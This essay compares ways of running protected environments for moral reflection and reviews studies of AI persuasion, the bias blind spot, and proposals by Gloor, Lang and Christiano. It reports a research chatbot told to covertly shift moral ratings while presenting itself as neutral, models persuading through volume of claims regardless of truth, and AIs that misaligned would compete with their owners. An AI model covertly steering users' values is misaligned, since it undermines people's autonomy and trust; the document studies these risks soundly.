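# Protected Environments for Moral Reflection: Competing Providers, Self-Administration or a Single Administrator

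## What a protected reflection environment is and who could run it

A protected reflection environment is a setting in which people can think about their values without anyone manipulating them. Much of the interest in the idea comes from writers on artificial intelligence, because people now take moral questions to AI systems, which can change the answers they reach. Somebody has to decide what is allowed into the environment, which advisers are available and when reflection ends. Competing companies or communities could make these decisions, individuals could make them for themselves, or a single state or international consortium could make them for everyone.

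AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human preferences, values or intentions. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the answers those people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences can be satisfied whether a system respected people or changed what they wanted, so measuring satisfaction doesn't show which happened. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how much of her salary she ought to give away, and over weeks of conversation she comes to think she owes less than she used to. She gives less, feels content and rates the assistant highly. An assistant that had left her view alone and helped her act on it could have earned the same rating. If an AI acts on what people want, anything that changes what they want also changes what the AI does,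 and the AI itself may cause that change.

Better alignment could make this worse. People are more likely to trust a model that seems to share their values, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that this trust gives the model more influence over those values. A developer who then trains the next model on the same users' feedback is training it partly on views the last model helped form.

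Freezing everyone's present values would stop the loop, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that anchoring people to their current values could cut them off from the experiences through which values often change. A protected environment therefore has the harder task of letting people change their minds while keeping out some of the influences that could change them.

### How far AI moves moral views

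Three preprints from 2026 measure the influence directly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated the immorality of eight short scenes on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scene a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class; in another a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating. The researchers had instructed it to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and never to reveal the direction. In the other four rounds it talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

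Ratings that the chatbot pushed down fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average, and were 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. Ratings that it pushed up rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people provided data for this comparison. The average hardly changed after neutral chats. Teng and colleagues measure the effects in Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by the spread of the scores, and report values between 0.7 and 1.6 straight after the conversation and between 1.0 and 2.1 at follow-up. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

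Those figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because it always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time even without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral rounds into those with high and those with low starting ratings. Within the session, the persuaded ratings moved and the matching neutral ones did not, which supports a real immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the high neutral ratings had dropped as well. The check compares the second rating with the third, so it doesn't show how much of the two-week shift would remain after subtracting that drift. Pooling both directions gives a *d* of only 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, but the test statistics printed beside these values imply about 0.49 and 0.31, so the claim that the effect grew with time is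 doubtful.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied a less pointed kind of influence. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One reasoned from deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian principles, on which the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two systems a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The two theories disagree in half the dilemmas, where a harmful act brings about the better outcome. In the other half, the harmful act does not, and both theories reject it. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves gives separate scores for their deontological and utilitarian inclinations.

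Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Both groups had talked to a slanted system, and the experiment had no group without AI. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who answered alone. Compared with them, users of the deontological system scored 0.77 higher on the deontological measure, and users of the utilitarian system scored 0.67 higher on the utilitarian measure. That experiment had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long these differences would last.

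Both experiments tested people on the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some of the shift could be memory of particular answers. The second experiment offers some evidence against this, because Lyu and colleagues also asked about 11 public policies that the systems had never raised, from compulsory organ donation to restrictions on owning guns. People with a stronger deontological inclination were less willing to vote for each of them. The policies don't share a political leaning, and the researchers' explanation is that people who worry more about doing wrong become warier of endorsing any change. The utilitarian system had no detectable effect of this kind. The evidence is indirect, because the analysis estimates the system's effect on votes through its effect on the measured inclination. A plain difference in votes between the groups would have been stronger evidence.

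The studies with the largest samples and the longest follow-up measured political attitudes and charitable giving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford first posted in June, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about UK policies, and participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation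 with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a control group that had chatted about a neutral subject.

Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. If moral judgements behave like policy opinions, the two-week results from Hong Kong and Cambridge may reflect a shift that mostly wears off later. But moral judgements may behave differently from policy opinions, and nobody has yet tested them over a longer period.

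Hackenburg and colleagues also traced the models' advantage largely to the number of claims they made, a finding that bears on the design of any protected environment. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy mattered much less. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to the participant's sense that the other side had made things up.

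Whether a change of mind is good depends largely on how it comes about. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes being convinced by an adviser's reasons from deferring, which means accepting a conclusion because the adviser gave it. In three studies of everyday choices between self-interest and helping others, people said they trusted human advisers more, but advice labelled as coming from an AI influenced them just as much. An AI that had just performed badly was as persuasive as one that had performed well. Adding good reasons to a recommendation did not make it more persuasive, although absurd reasons seemed to make it less so. People were apparently checking that each answer looked good enough, which is a weak standard for adopting a moral view.

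No study has measured the effects of years of exposure, or of hundreds of conversations between one person and the same assistant, which is the ordinary pattern of use. Repetition might sustain an effect that fades after a single conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the open questions. The persuading systems in the three preprints had instructions either to shift opinion or to argue from one moral theory, so the results show what a slanted system can do but provide little evidence about an assistant with no such instructions. None of the experiments let participants hear rival AI systems argue opposite sides of the same question, which is roughly what a market in advisers would offer.

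### Environment, strategy, administrator

In the post *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor divides moral reflection into an environment and a strategy. The reflection environment is the set of options a person has, including the information, advisers, companions and tools within reach. The reflection strategy is how the person uses them. Strategies range from conservative, which means guarding existing convictions, to open-minded, which means trying to learn as much as possible before forming any. The terms also fit ordinary settings, though Gloor had in mind an idealized retreat with a superintelligent adviser. A person with a chatbot, a shelf of books and four friends has a reflection environment, even if nobody designed it.

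Distinguishing the environment from a person's strategy for reflection prevents a common confusion about what protection can achieve. People in an environment free of manipulation may still never question anything, because that is their strategy. Two people can also leave the same honest environment with different values, and that difference alone doesn't show that somebody manipulated one of them.

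An administrator is whoever sets and enforces the rules of an environment, including what gets in, who advises and when reflection ends. Capture means that someone controls the administrator and uses it to steer the conclusions people reach. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment is a small-scale example of steering that users might not notice. Its instructions cast it as an "ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and in the same passage told it to subtly influence the user's rating. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that people missed the attempt to influence them. This doesn't strictly follow, since people can notice pressure and still like its source, but the participants' ratings didn't reveal the attempt.

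Exit is the practical ability to move to another environment or to live outside one. A formal right to leave is not enough if a person would have to leave behind their friends, records and familiar advisers, or if time in the environment has led them to believe that nothing outside is worth hearing.

### Three ways to run one

In a competitive system, organizations such as companies, religious communities and universities each offer an environment, and people choose among them. Nobody has to decide in advance which way of reflecting is right. A provider that manipulates its members risks losing them, and if one provider is captured, the others remain, and people can compare the different conclusions their members reach. All of this assumes that people can tell a good environment from a bad one. In the experiments, participants were about as ready to follow an adviser with a poor record as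 one with a good record, and they seldom sensed which conversations contained false claims. They could not switch to a competitor, so the experiments did not test a market, but the results weaken the hope that customers will police the providers.

Competition between providers can fail in two opposite ways. People may sort themselves into echo chambers, groups whose members hear mostly agreement and have learned to distrust outsiders. A provider can profit from this, especially if its AI is sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Alternatively, one provider may attract nearly everyone and become the single administrator because of its appeal, without anyone having examined whether it suits the role.

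In self-administration, the person who reflects also runs the environment. This suits anyone who distrusts both companies and governments, since there is no central office that an outsider could seize to steer thousands of people at once. However, it leaves people exposed to their own biases. Someone who picks the advisers, the reading and the stopping point can easily pick ones that confirm what they already believed, and must then rely on the same judgement that made the mistake to find it. Full independence is also hard to achieve. A person who reflects alone with an AI adviser still depends on the firm that trained it, and Hackenburg and colleagues observe that suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

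A sanctuary is a single protected environment that a state or consortium runs for everyone. Its administrator has no competitors, so it has less reason to flatter or hurry people. It could adopt rules that a competing provider might not dare to adopt alone, such as a cap on the length and speed of AI messages. Such a cap removed the models' advantage over debaters in the experiment, but a company that imposed one might lose users to a faster service. A sanctuary could also protect people who would choose badly in a market or could not pay. A similar hope underlies proposals for a long reflection, a period in which all of humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps.

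The worry about a sanctuary is that it offers a single point of capture. Lyu and colleagues shifted participants' answers to moral dilemmas by choosing which moral theory an AI system would argue from, and in a sanctuary a choice like that would reach the whole population. Its influence would also be harder to detect. The researchers could measure each system's effect by comparing participants with a group that answered the same dilemmas without AI, but there would be no such group if everyone were inside one environment.

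The arrangements can overlap. A state could license competing providers and set minimum rules for them, and a person could rent the tools for a self-run environment from one of those providers.

### Five questions for comparing them

Direct comparisons of the three arrangements are rare, and nobody has run any of them at full scale with advanced AI. There are a few proposals, and there is evidence from institutions that resemble a reflection environment in some respects: chatbot companies, discussion groups, citizens' conventions and public broadcasters. The resemblance is only partial. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, for instance, while an AI adviser can hold a separate conversation with each person and adjust to the replies. A citizens' convention closes after a set number of sessions, but moral reflection has no natural end point. Five questions apply to all these cases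 and help to identify what carries over to a reflection environment.

1. What stays out? Candidates include lies, advertising, AI systems built to persuade and, more dangerously, unwelcome opinions. An environment that admits everything protects nobody, while one that excludes too much also shuts out the argument that would have corrected a mistake.

2. Who decides that? The answer may be a company, the members, a public body or the person reflecting. A rule against manipulation needs someone to say what counts as manipulation, and that person gains a good deal of power over the outcome.

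3. How do people notice errors? The experiments suggest that a member's own sense of having been misled is a poor alarm. Something else has to do the work, such as outside researchers, rival environments or records that members can check later.

4. How do people leave? What matters is the cost of leaving in practice, and whether anything worth going to exists outside.

5. What happens if the administrator turns bad? Members of a competing provider can move, if they notice in time. Someone who runs their own environment needs friends or earlier commitments strong enough to interrupt them. In a sanctuary the remedy has to come from a court, a legislature or some other body that the administrator does not control, and it has to come before lock-in, the point at which later reflection can no longer undo a commitment to particular values or rules.

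## A person who runs their own environment: Lukas Gloor's thought experiment

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor doubts that there are moral truths independent of anyone's outlook, yet he thinks a person can still be wrong about what to value. They can be mistaken about their "idealized values", the values they would hold if they were "perfectly wise and informed". To make this idea concrete, he describes a procedure that a person with unlimited time and resources might go through in an environment they run themselves.

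Gloor calls one version "My favorite thinking environment". The person lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, while the outside world is paused. A superintelligent AI answers questions about schools of philosophy and is supposed to advise without favouring any values. Gloor concedes that it can't be wholly neutral, because doing philosophy requires a method, and choosing a method involves some philosophical commitments.

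The adviser can also set up experiments in virtual reality. A person could run a copy of their younger self who reads the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after discovering the blog LessWrong instead of before, and see whether the copy ends up with different values. They could test themselves for bias by simulating a life in which they were born poor, or with another gender or ethnicity. They could also talk to simulated historical figures, study how other people's reflection turned out, or give a copy greater intelligence or new kinds of emotion. The copies write reports on what they learned, and the person may let a trusted copy make the final decision. At the end, the person or that copy gives the AI a precise statement of values.

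Gloor designed this environment to give the person as much control as possible. They decide what to ask, which experiments to run, if any, and when to stop.

### Judgement calls and pitfalls

A person who runs their own environment has to make decisions whose effects are hard to foresee. Years of solitude could make them lonely or bored, which might distort their conclusions, but companions would influence them too. People try to impress those around them and sympathize with the values of those they love. Someone who brings a devout sister may reach different conclusions from someone who brings three utilitarian colleagues.

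The person must also decide whether to alter their own mind. Gloor suggests asking whether they would still trust the altered version's judgement, but they have to answer using the judgement that the change would replace. The order in which they learn things also matters, because if people grow more attached to a principle each time they fit it together with everything else they know, the principles they meet first have an advantage. Any wording the adviser uses may also sway the person's answer, even if its designers wanted it to be neutral.

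Other difficulties come from the absence of status competition and urgent causes. Gloor, citing the online writer Wei Dai, notes that ordinary moral discussion is partly a competition for status. Without that competition, a person might think more carefully, or might drift towards extreme values that they could never live by. Nobody in the paused world needs rescuing from poverty, and there are no factory farms to close, so Gloor expects reflection to feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a long-planned novel. People might then care more about protecting a future utopia than about stopping present injustice, and he leaves open whether that would be good or bad.

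Gloor thinks a person could in theory avoid every pitfall on his list, but might fail in practice. The strangeness of the environment could cause a breakdown, or tempt someone to lock in values just to finish reflecting. Simulated people, including copies of oneself, may refuse to cooperate. Someone who sets up an experiment to compare pleasures could spend centuries inside it and forget their original ideals. Attackers might simulate a person's environment to try to influence their conclusions. The adviser could subtly pressure the person, particularly if it wrongly calculates that it knows their values better than they do.

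Some arguments may also persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many who taste it would give up all their other values for more. They might feel they had been convinced of a new morality, but an observer would see that something had gone wrong. A person who asks the adviser for arguments that persuade many people could get an argument that works this way. The risk is realistic, given that true and false claims were about equally persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

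### When to stop being open-minded

Gloor argues that neither a conservative nor an open-minded reflection strategy is best for everyone, even though these pitfalls might seem to favour the conservative one. He also argues that both extremes are bad for nearly everyone. A person at the conservative extreme has already made up their mind and gains nothing from reflecting, while a person at the open-minded extreme never finishes, because finishing means committing to something.

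Most people therefore have to decide when to start forming convictions. Gloor thinks there probably isn't a single correct morality. If there were, they could simply commit once they knew enough to recognize it. He compares "doing good" to "athletic fitness", which can mean the body of a marathon runner or a sprinter. Further study won't show which is the true kind of fitness, and someone who waits for the correct account of doing good may likewise wait forever.

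Gloor also argues that staying open-minded is not automatically the safe default. Setting up a reflection procedure already takes many judgement calls, and someone fit to make them may be equally fit to settle some moral questions. People also have more practice with basic moral questions than with designing a sequence of simulated lives, so their moral intuitions may be more reliable. But people who understand the options poorly have a lot to gain from staying open-minded. Intelligent and decent people have often failed to recognize moral catastrophes around them, and Gloor expects better thinking conditions to bring further surprises.

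Wei Dai objected in the comments that he is too confused about things like consciousness to form moral convictions safely. He also asked what would stop him changing his mind the next time he heard a persuasive argument. The only method he could think of was to block out opposing arguments, which he called a "dangerous hack". Gloor replied that a conviction is something much weaker, roughly a confident expectation of not changing one's mind, together with a concern about changing it for bad reasons. He wouldn't much mind if peer pressure taught him to like beetroot, but he would mind if it gave him new moral convictions. He agreed that questions about consciousness can wait, but argued that people can't put off deciding how far to live for themselves and how far for others, because they answer that question every day by how they live.

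If Gloor is right, there is no correct degree of open-mindedness for an outside administrator to impose on everyone. This is a good argument for letting people run their own environments, but it also means that nothing in an overconfident person's environment requires them to hear their views challenged.

### The bias blind spot

Self-administration therefore depends on whether people can tell when their own judgement has gone wrong. Psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a pattern known as the bias blind spot.

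Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) demonstrated it in three studies in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They first gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The gap was smaller when 30 students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 against 5.85). A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found the same tendency.

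In the second study, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student. The researchers then told the students that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said it would be less flattering. The rest said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of them were presumably right, but probably not so many.

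In the third study, 20 pairs of strangers took a fake test of social intelligence. One member of each pair, chosen at random, received a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test more valid than their partner did. Members of these pairs rated the influence of the score on their partner's opinion at 4.30 out of 7 on average, and its influence on their own at 3.57. A second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, produced a gap too small to be statistically reliable.

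These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, registered their plans and then repeated parts of the work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The combined gap was 1.00 in Cohen's *d*, compared with 0.86 in the original. After reading about the tendency to rate oneself above average, only 21 per cent of the Hong Kong students and 18 per cent of the Americans conceded that they had rated themselves too favourably. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the original 24 per cent, because they cover all participants and the original covers only those who had rated themselves above average.

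Pronin and colleagues had found no blind spot for failings that people can easily observe in themselves, such as procrastination, but the larger samples showed a gap of 0.34, smaller than the gap for biases. This still fits the usual explanation. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias is largely unconscious, but they judge others by what they do.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies in which neither cognitive ability nor a more careful style of thinking went with a smaller blind spot. People of higher ability had, if anything, a slightly larger one, though most research finds that ability reduces other biases or makes no difference to them. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so admitting to bias is not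 enough to correct it. The blind spot is also extremely common. In another study, only one of 661 participants claimed to be more biased than average, according to *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2015).

None of this research followed people through moral reflection, and a person with years to think might do better than a student filling in a questionnaire. Company managers and state officials presumably have the same blind spot, but they work among colleagues, rivals and critics who can see what they miss. In Gloor's environment, such people are present only if the person invites them.

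His simulated experiments offer a partial answer. If a person compares what two copies concluded after different upbringings, bias would appear as a difference between the two reports, so the person doesn't have to detect it by introspection. But they still have to choose which upbringings to compare, and people are unlikely to test for a bias they don't suspect.

### Which self should the adviser follow?

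An AI adviser might provide the missing check. Gloor's adviser is meant to be neutral, but developers could also build one that helps users live by their own values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (*Philosophy & Technology*), argues that such an adviser faces an "Anchoring Problem". People's values change, so it is unclear which version of the person the adviser should serve. It can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever values they now profess.

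Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose generous host offers her a meat dish. Suppose she gave up meat on moral grounds five years ago and began eating it again last winter. In spring she told her adviser she wanted to become more thoughtful about food.

If the adviser follows her present self, it tells her to accept the dish, since she eats meat now. This respects her current choices but doesn't help her if they are a lapse she regrets. If it follows her past self, it tells her to refuse, which holds her to a promise she may have had good reasons to abandon. The self she aspires to be gives no clear answer here, though it seems a better guide and Lang's adviser aims to bring users closer to it. She would refuse if she wants to be a strict vegetarian, but if she wants to be a thoughtful eater, she might decide that the host's kindness matters more than one meal. As Lang points out, people's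 aspirations can be vague, romanticized or contradictory, and they also change.

Now suppose the adviser recommends refusing and she answers that she no longer thinks eating meat is wrong. The adviser may have misunderstood her values from the start. She may have changed her mind. Or she may still believe that eating meat is wrong and be making excuses because the dish smells good, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. She might say the same words in either of the last two cases.

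Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser might ask what changed, and whether she has found her ideals too demanding before and then lived up to them. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser asks for. If she felt she had betrayed herself, that would suggest weakness of will, while feeling estranged from her old ideal would suggest a real change. Lang admits that such signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he was acting better than his principles. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its model of her unchanged and waits.

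Co-reasoning would probably catch some excuses, but nobody has yet tested an adviser of this kind, and it reduces her self-rule. The adviser can't stop her eating the meat, but it can refuse to treat her change of mind as real until she explains it. This favours articulate people, who can talk their way past the questions, over people who have changed for reasons they can't express. The adviser also needs a theory of how values change. Lang argues that users can't be allowed to customize this theory, because the adviser might then approve a revision to its own rules for approving revisions, and so undermine its authority. Its developers must therefore choose the theory, which makes them administrators of part of the environment.

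Lang also considers the danger that users will trust the adviser too much. If it tells a user that she is someone who puts family first, she may believe it and become that person. He recommends that advisers influence users as little as possible by default, and expects many of them to send users to other people for their views. He suggests that many separate personal advisers would be less dangerous than one central system. That is plausible if they are independent, but advisers built on the same company's model could have the same slant.

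### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for a person to set some rules before they begin. They might forbid themselves to make a final statement of values in the first year, or have the adviser end any simulation after a week. These rules would guard against addiction and hasty lock-in. Gloor accepts that people who distrust their ability to resist unwanted changes have a good reason to settle some convictions early. The drawback is that the rules bind a later self who may know more than the earlier self who set them. Somebody else also has to enforce the rules, because a rule that the later self can cancel at will protects very little.

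Gloor also mentions a much stricter arrangement, in which a superintelligent AI writes a tree of yes-or-no questions and the person's answers determine which type of values they are assigned, as in a personality quiz. Its designers could ensure it never produced fanatical results. Gloor wouldn't want to use it, because he would have too little understanding of the outcome and too little control over it.

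The person could also repeat the reflection from different starting points, with the books in another order or different companions. If the runs agree, the person has some reason to trust the result. If they disagree, Gloor would say that the person's values are under-defined, meaning that nothing about them determines a unique answer. The person keeps most of their self-rule, because they still decide what to do with the results, but they are also free to pick the run they like best. They could give up that freedom by promising in advance to accept only what the runs agree on. Even then, agreement is weaker evidence if the same adviser took part in every run, since the adviser's influence could be why the runs agree. Full repetition also requires copies of a mind, which nobody can make. People today could only approximate it, for instance by putting the same question to several unrelated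 AI systems.

A person can also instruct their adviser to disagree with them. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that disagrees with users on divisive subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. The paper follows John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view is worth hearing because it may be true or partly true, and because even a false one helps people understand their own position. The aim is to help users become clearer about their values, whether or not they change their minds. The researchers don't count a move towards the middle of a scale as success, since it could equally reflect fatigue or deference.

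A user of CONSIDER picks a subject and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for them to confirm or correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments the opponent won't give up. A third agent argues from this profile, while asking questions and trying to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Because the profile is complete before the argument begins, the opponent should be less likely to drift towards the user's wording and assumptions. Afterwards, the software reports where the two sides agreed and differed, which moral concerns came up, and how much "epistemic humility" the user showed.

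Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with people, which is harder. They might adopt the system's summary of their beliefs in place of their own, and the confirmation step only partly guards against this. Opposition could harden their views or turn the exchange into a contest. The language model might also draw its opponents from a narrow range of moral outlooks, so that users mistake one version of the other side for the whole of it.

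Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have so far produced a working design and this list of risks. They have not yet measured whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values, so it isn't evidence that a disagreeing adviser corrects bias. It does show that developers can build one with existing language models and detailed instructions. Users seem to give up little self-rule, since they can close the program whenever they like, but the developers choose its subjects, style of argument and standard of humility. The freedom to leave is also a weakness, because people tend to prefer advisers who agree with them and may stop using the ones that don't.

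In outside review, another person, such as a friend, reads the records of someone's reflection and looks for signs of manipulation or self-deception. The blind spot experiments support this remedy, because people were better at suspecting bias in a partner than in themselves. But Pronin and colleagues argue that people also tend to blame disagreement on the other side's bias. A reviewer may therefore mistake an honest change of mind for a distortion, and the person under review may dismiss a fair criticism as biased. A reviewer who can only comment leaves the person in control but is easy to ignore, while one who can overturn the result has become the administrator. As a compromise, the person could let the friend postpone the final statement of values by a few months, with no say over what it contains.

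## Communities that reflect separately: Christiano's proposal and Wei Dai's objections

People who reflect alone may have nobody to notice their mistakes. A community can supply critics, but its members can also manipulate one another, and communities compete for money, territory and followers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that people hand this competition over to AI systems, so that it has less effect on what they come to value. He calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. Wei Dai objects that people may have learned to deliberate well only because competition forced them to.

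### Leaving the competition to AI

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking with others and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He worries that competition favours communities that can win a fight, that hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and that adopt the ideologies that spread best. He expects competition to become faster and more complex as AI systems take part.

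One remedy would be to pause competition until people have worked out what they want. Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. To pause, they would have to stop fighting and stop any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. He doesn't dismiss the idea, but he thinks it is too uncertain and distant to rely on. Alice and Bob could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of competition would change them and therefore the conclusions they reached.

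Aligned AI would let them do both at once. Alice and Bob each give an AI the job of earning money, keeping its owner safe and fighting on its owner's behalf if necessary. Eventually the AIs are so capable that Alice's and Bob's own efforts make almost no difference, so the two are free to think while their AIs shield them from the contest outside. Once Alice has a clearer idea of what she values, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered.

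The plan fails if the AIs are misaligned, because Alice's AI would then end up competing with her, and the future would reflect whatever goals the most capable AIs happened to pursue. The plan also requires an AI that looks after Alice to gather influence about as well as one that cares only about winning, or she will have little left to direct. One commenter argued that in a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she wants her AI to do. The AI would then have to ask her to think about the contest it was supposed to keep away from her.

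Christiano imagines fairly ordinary life inside this arrangement. People are no longer hungry or sick, but they still talk, raise children and change their own nature in small steps, because that is the kind of moral change people know and trust. He envisioned biological humans deliberating for at least ten years, perhaps as long as a generation, but later conceded that even this might be unrealistic.

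Decoupling would produce many environments with different rules, as a market in providers would. But a provider that serves people badly can lose customers. Under perfect decoupling, nobody gains or loses resources because of how they deliberate, so a community that reasons badly keeps everything it has.

### Persuasion belongs to both

The proposal depends on telling deliberation and competition apart, and Christiano admits that persuasion is often both. Alice needs to talk to other people to settle conflicts, learn from experiences she hasn't had and hear the best case for a view from someone who takes it seriously. Contact with others also helps keep her sane. But each conversation gives Bob a chance to leave things out, mislead her or play on her fears. Aligned AI doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that faithfully does what Bob wants will help him manipulate Alice if he wants to.

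The threat of manipulation also makes it harder to go slowly. If Alice expects Bob to become clever enough to manipulate her, she has a reason to enhance her own mind first, or to rely on an AI she doesn't fully trust, even though she might have preferred to do neither.

Christiano has only partial answers, and he expects the result to be messy. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. They could still deal with each other but couldn't really learn from each other. Alternatively, they could stay in contact and agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Such an agreement might be unworkable across a large society, but the society could divide into communities that each make their own agreement.

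Such an agreement needs a definition of manipulation and a way to enforce it, and Dai thought almost nobody was working on either. Any definition would also put some people at a disadvantage. Limits on political advertising hurt people with money to spend, and limits on shouting hurt people whose positions sound best in a shouting match. Christiano expects people with these advantages to use them against decoupling while they still can. He also suggests communities may need to agree early if they suspect somebody is manipulating the rules to gain power.

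### The problem of meeting again

Separation prevents manipulation only while it lasts. Suppose two communities spend fifty years apart, and one returns with a new argument that the suffering of insects matters far more than anyone had believed. The other community can't easily tell whether the argument is sound or merely designed to persuade. Listening carefully may not help, since participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seldom sensed that a conversation contained false claims.

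Christiano acknowledges that either side may have become hostile during the separation. If one has, the other may find it very hard to negotiate with it in good faith until technology has more or less stopped advancing. A commenter suggested that this mistrust could lead to small communities whose members trust one another and go on deliberating, but who cannot pass on their insights to the rest of the world.

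He mentions two remedies, which he considers exotic. The communities could share details of their histories, so that each could check how the other arrived at its views. Or their members could join new communities, built for the purpose, whose origins both sides trust. But a shared history is useful only if it is complete, and a hostile community would have a strong reason to edit its own. New communities avoid that problem if the two sides can agree on who builds them.

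A change in the balance of power could also spoil the reunion. As long as Alice and Bob don't know whose AI will gain more influence, each has a selfish reason to promise to treat the other well. But if they talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete at full speed, Alice or Bob may become vastly more powerful than the other before they agree on anything, and would then no longer have that reason. They could hurry, but a rushed agreement might be far from the one they would reach with more time.

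Christiano has no real solution to this, although it worries him less than persuasion does. Alice and Bob might quickly agree on one small thing, such as avoiding any news of the contest until they have settled the rest. They might also agree to divide their resources long afterwards, based on a prediction of what they would have decided without that news. In his strangest suggestion, a victorious Alice simulates a world in which Bob won. If she does this carefully enough, she again has a reason to be generous, because she can't be sure that she isn't in a simulation herself, run by a victorious Bob to find out how generous she would be.

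### What competition may have been doing for people

Christiano favours decoupling on balance, but he finds the loss of competition frightening. Some people would never bother to think about how to use their resources, and some communities reason so poorly that they would reach insane conclusions. A careless person, given enough time, might build a misaligned AI or lose their mind. Today such people tend to lose ground to others who care more, reason better or take fewer risks. Under perfect decoupling they would keep their share of the future, and everybody else could only wait for them to "snap out of it".

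A careful person could imitate the discipline of competition by looking for choices that would make them lose out in the outside world and asking whether they endorsed those choices anyway. But Christiano fears that most people are not careful enough to do this reliably.

Dai thinks the problem may extend well beyond a careless minority. In his account, present standards of reasoning grew out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest. Other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered, or to keep up with their neighbours' standard of living. Perhaps almost nobody knows how to deliberate correctly without such pressure. In that case, a protected community would have nothing to keep its standards from declining.

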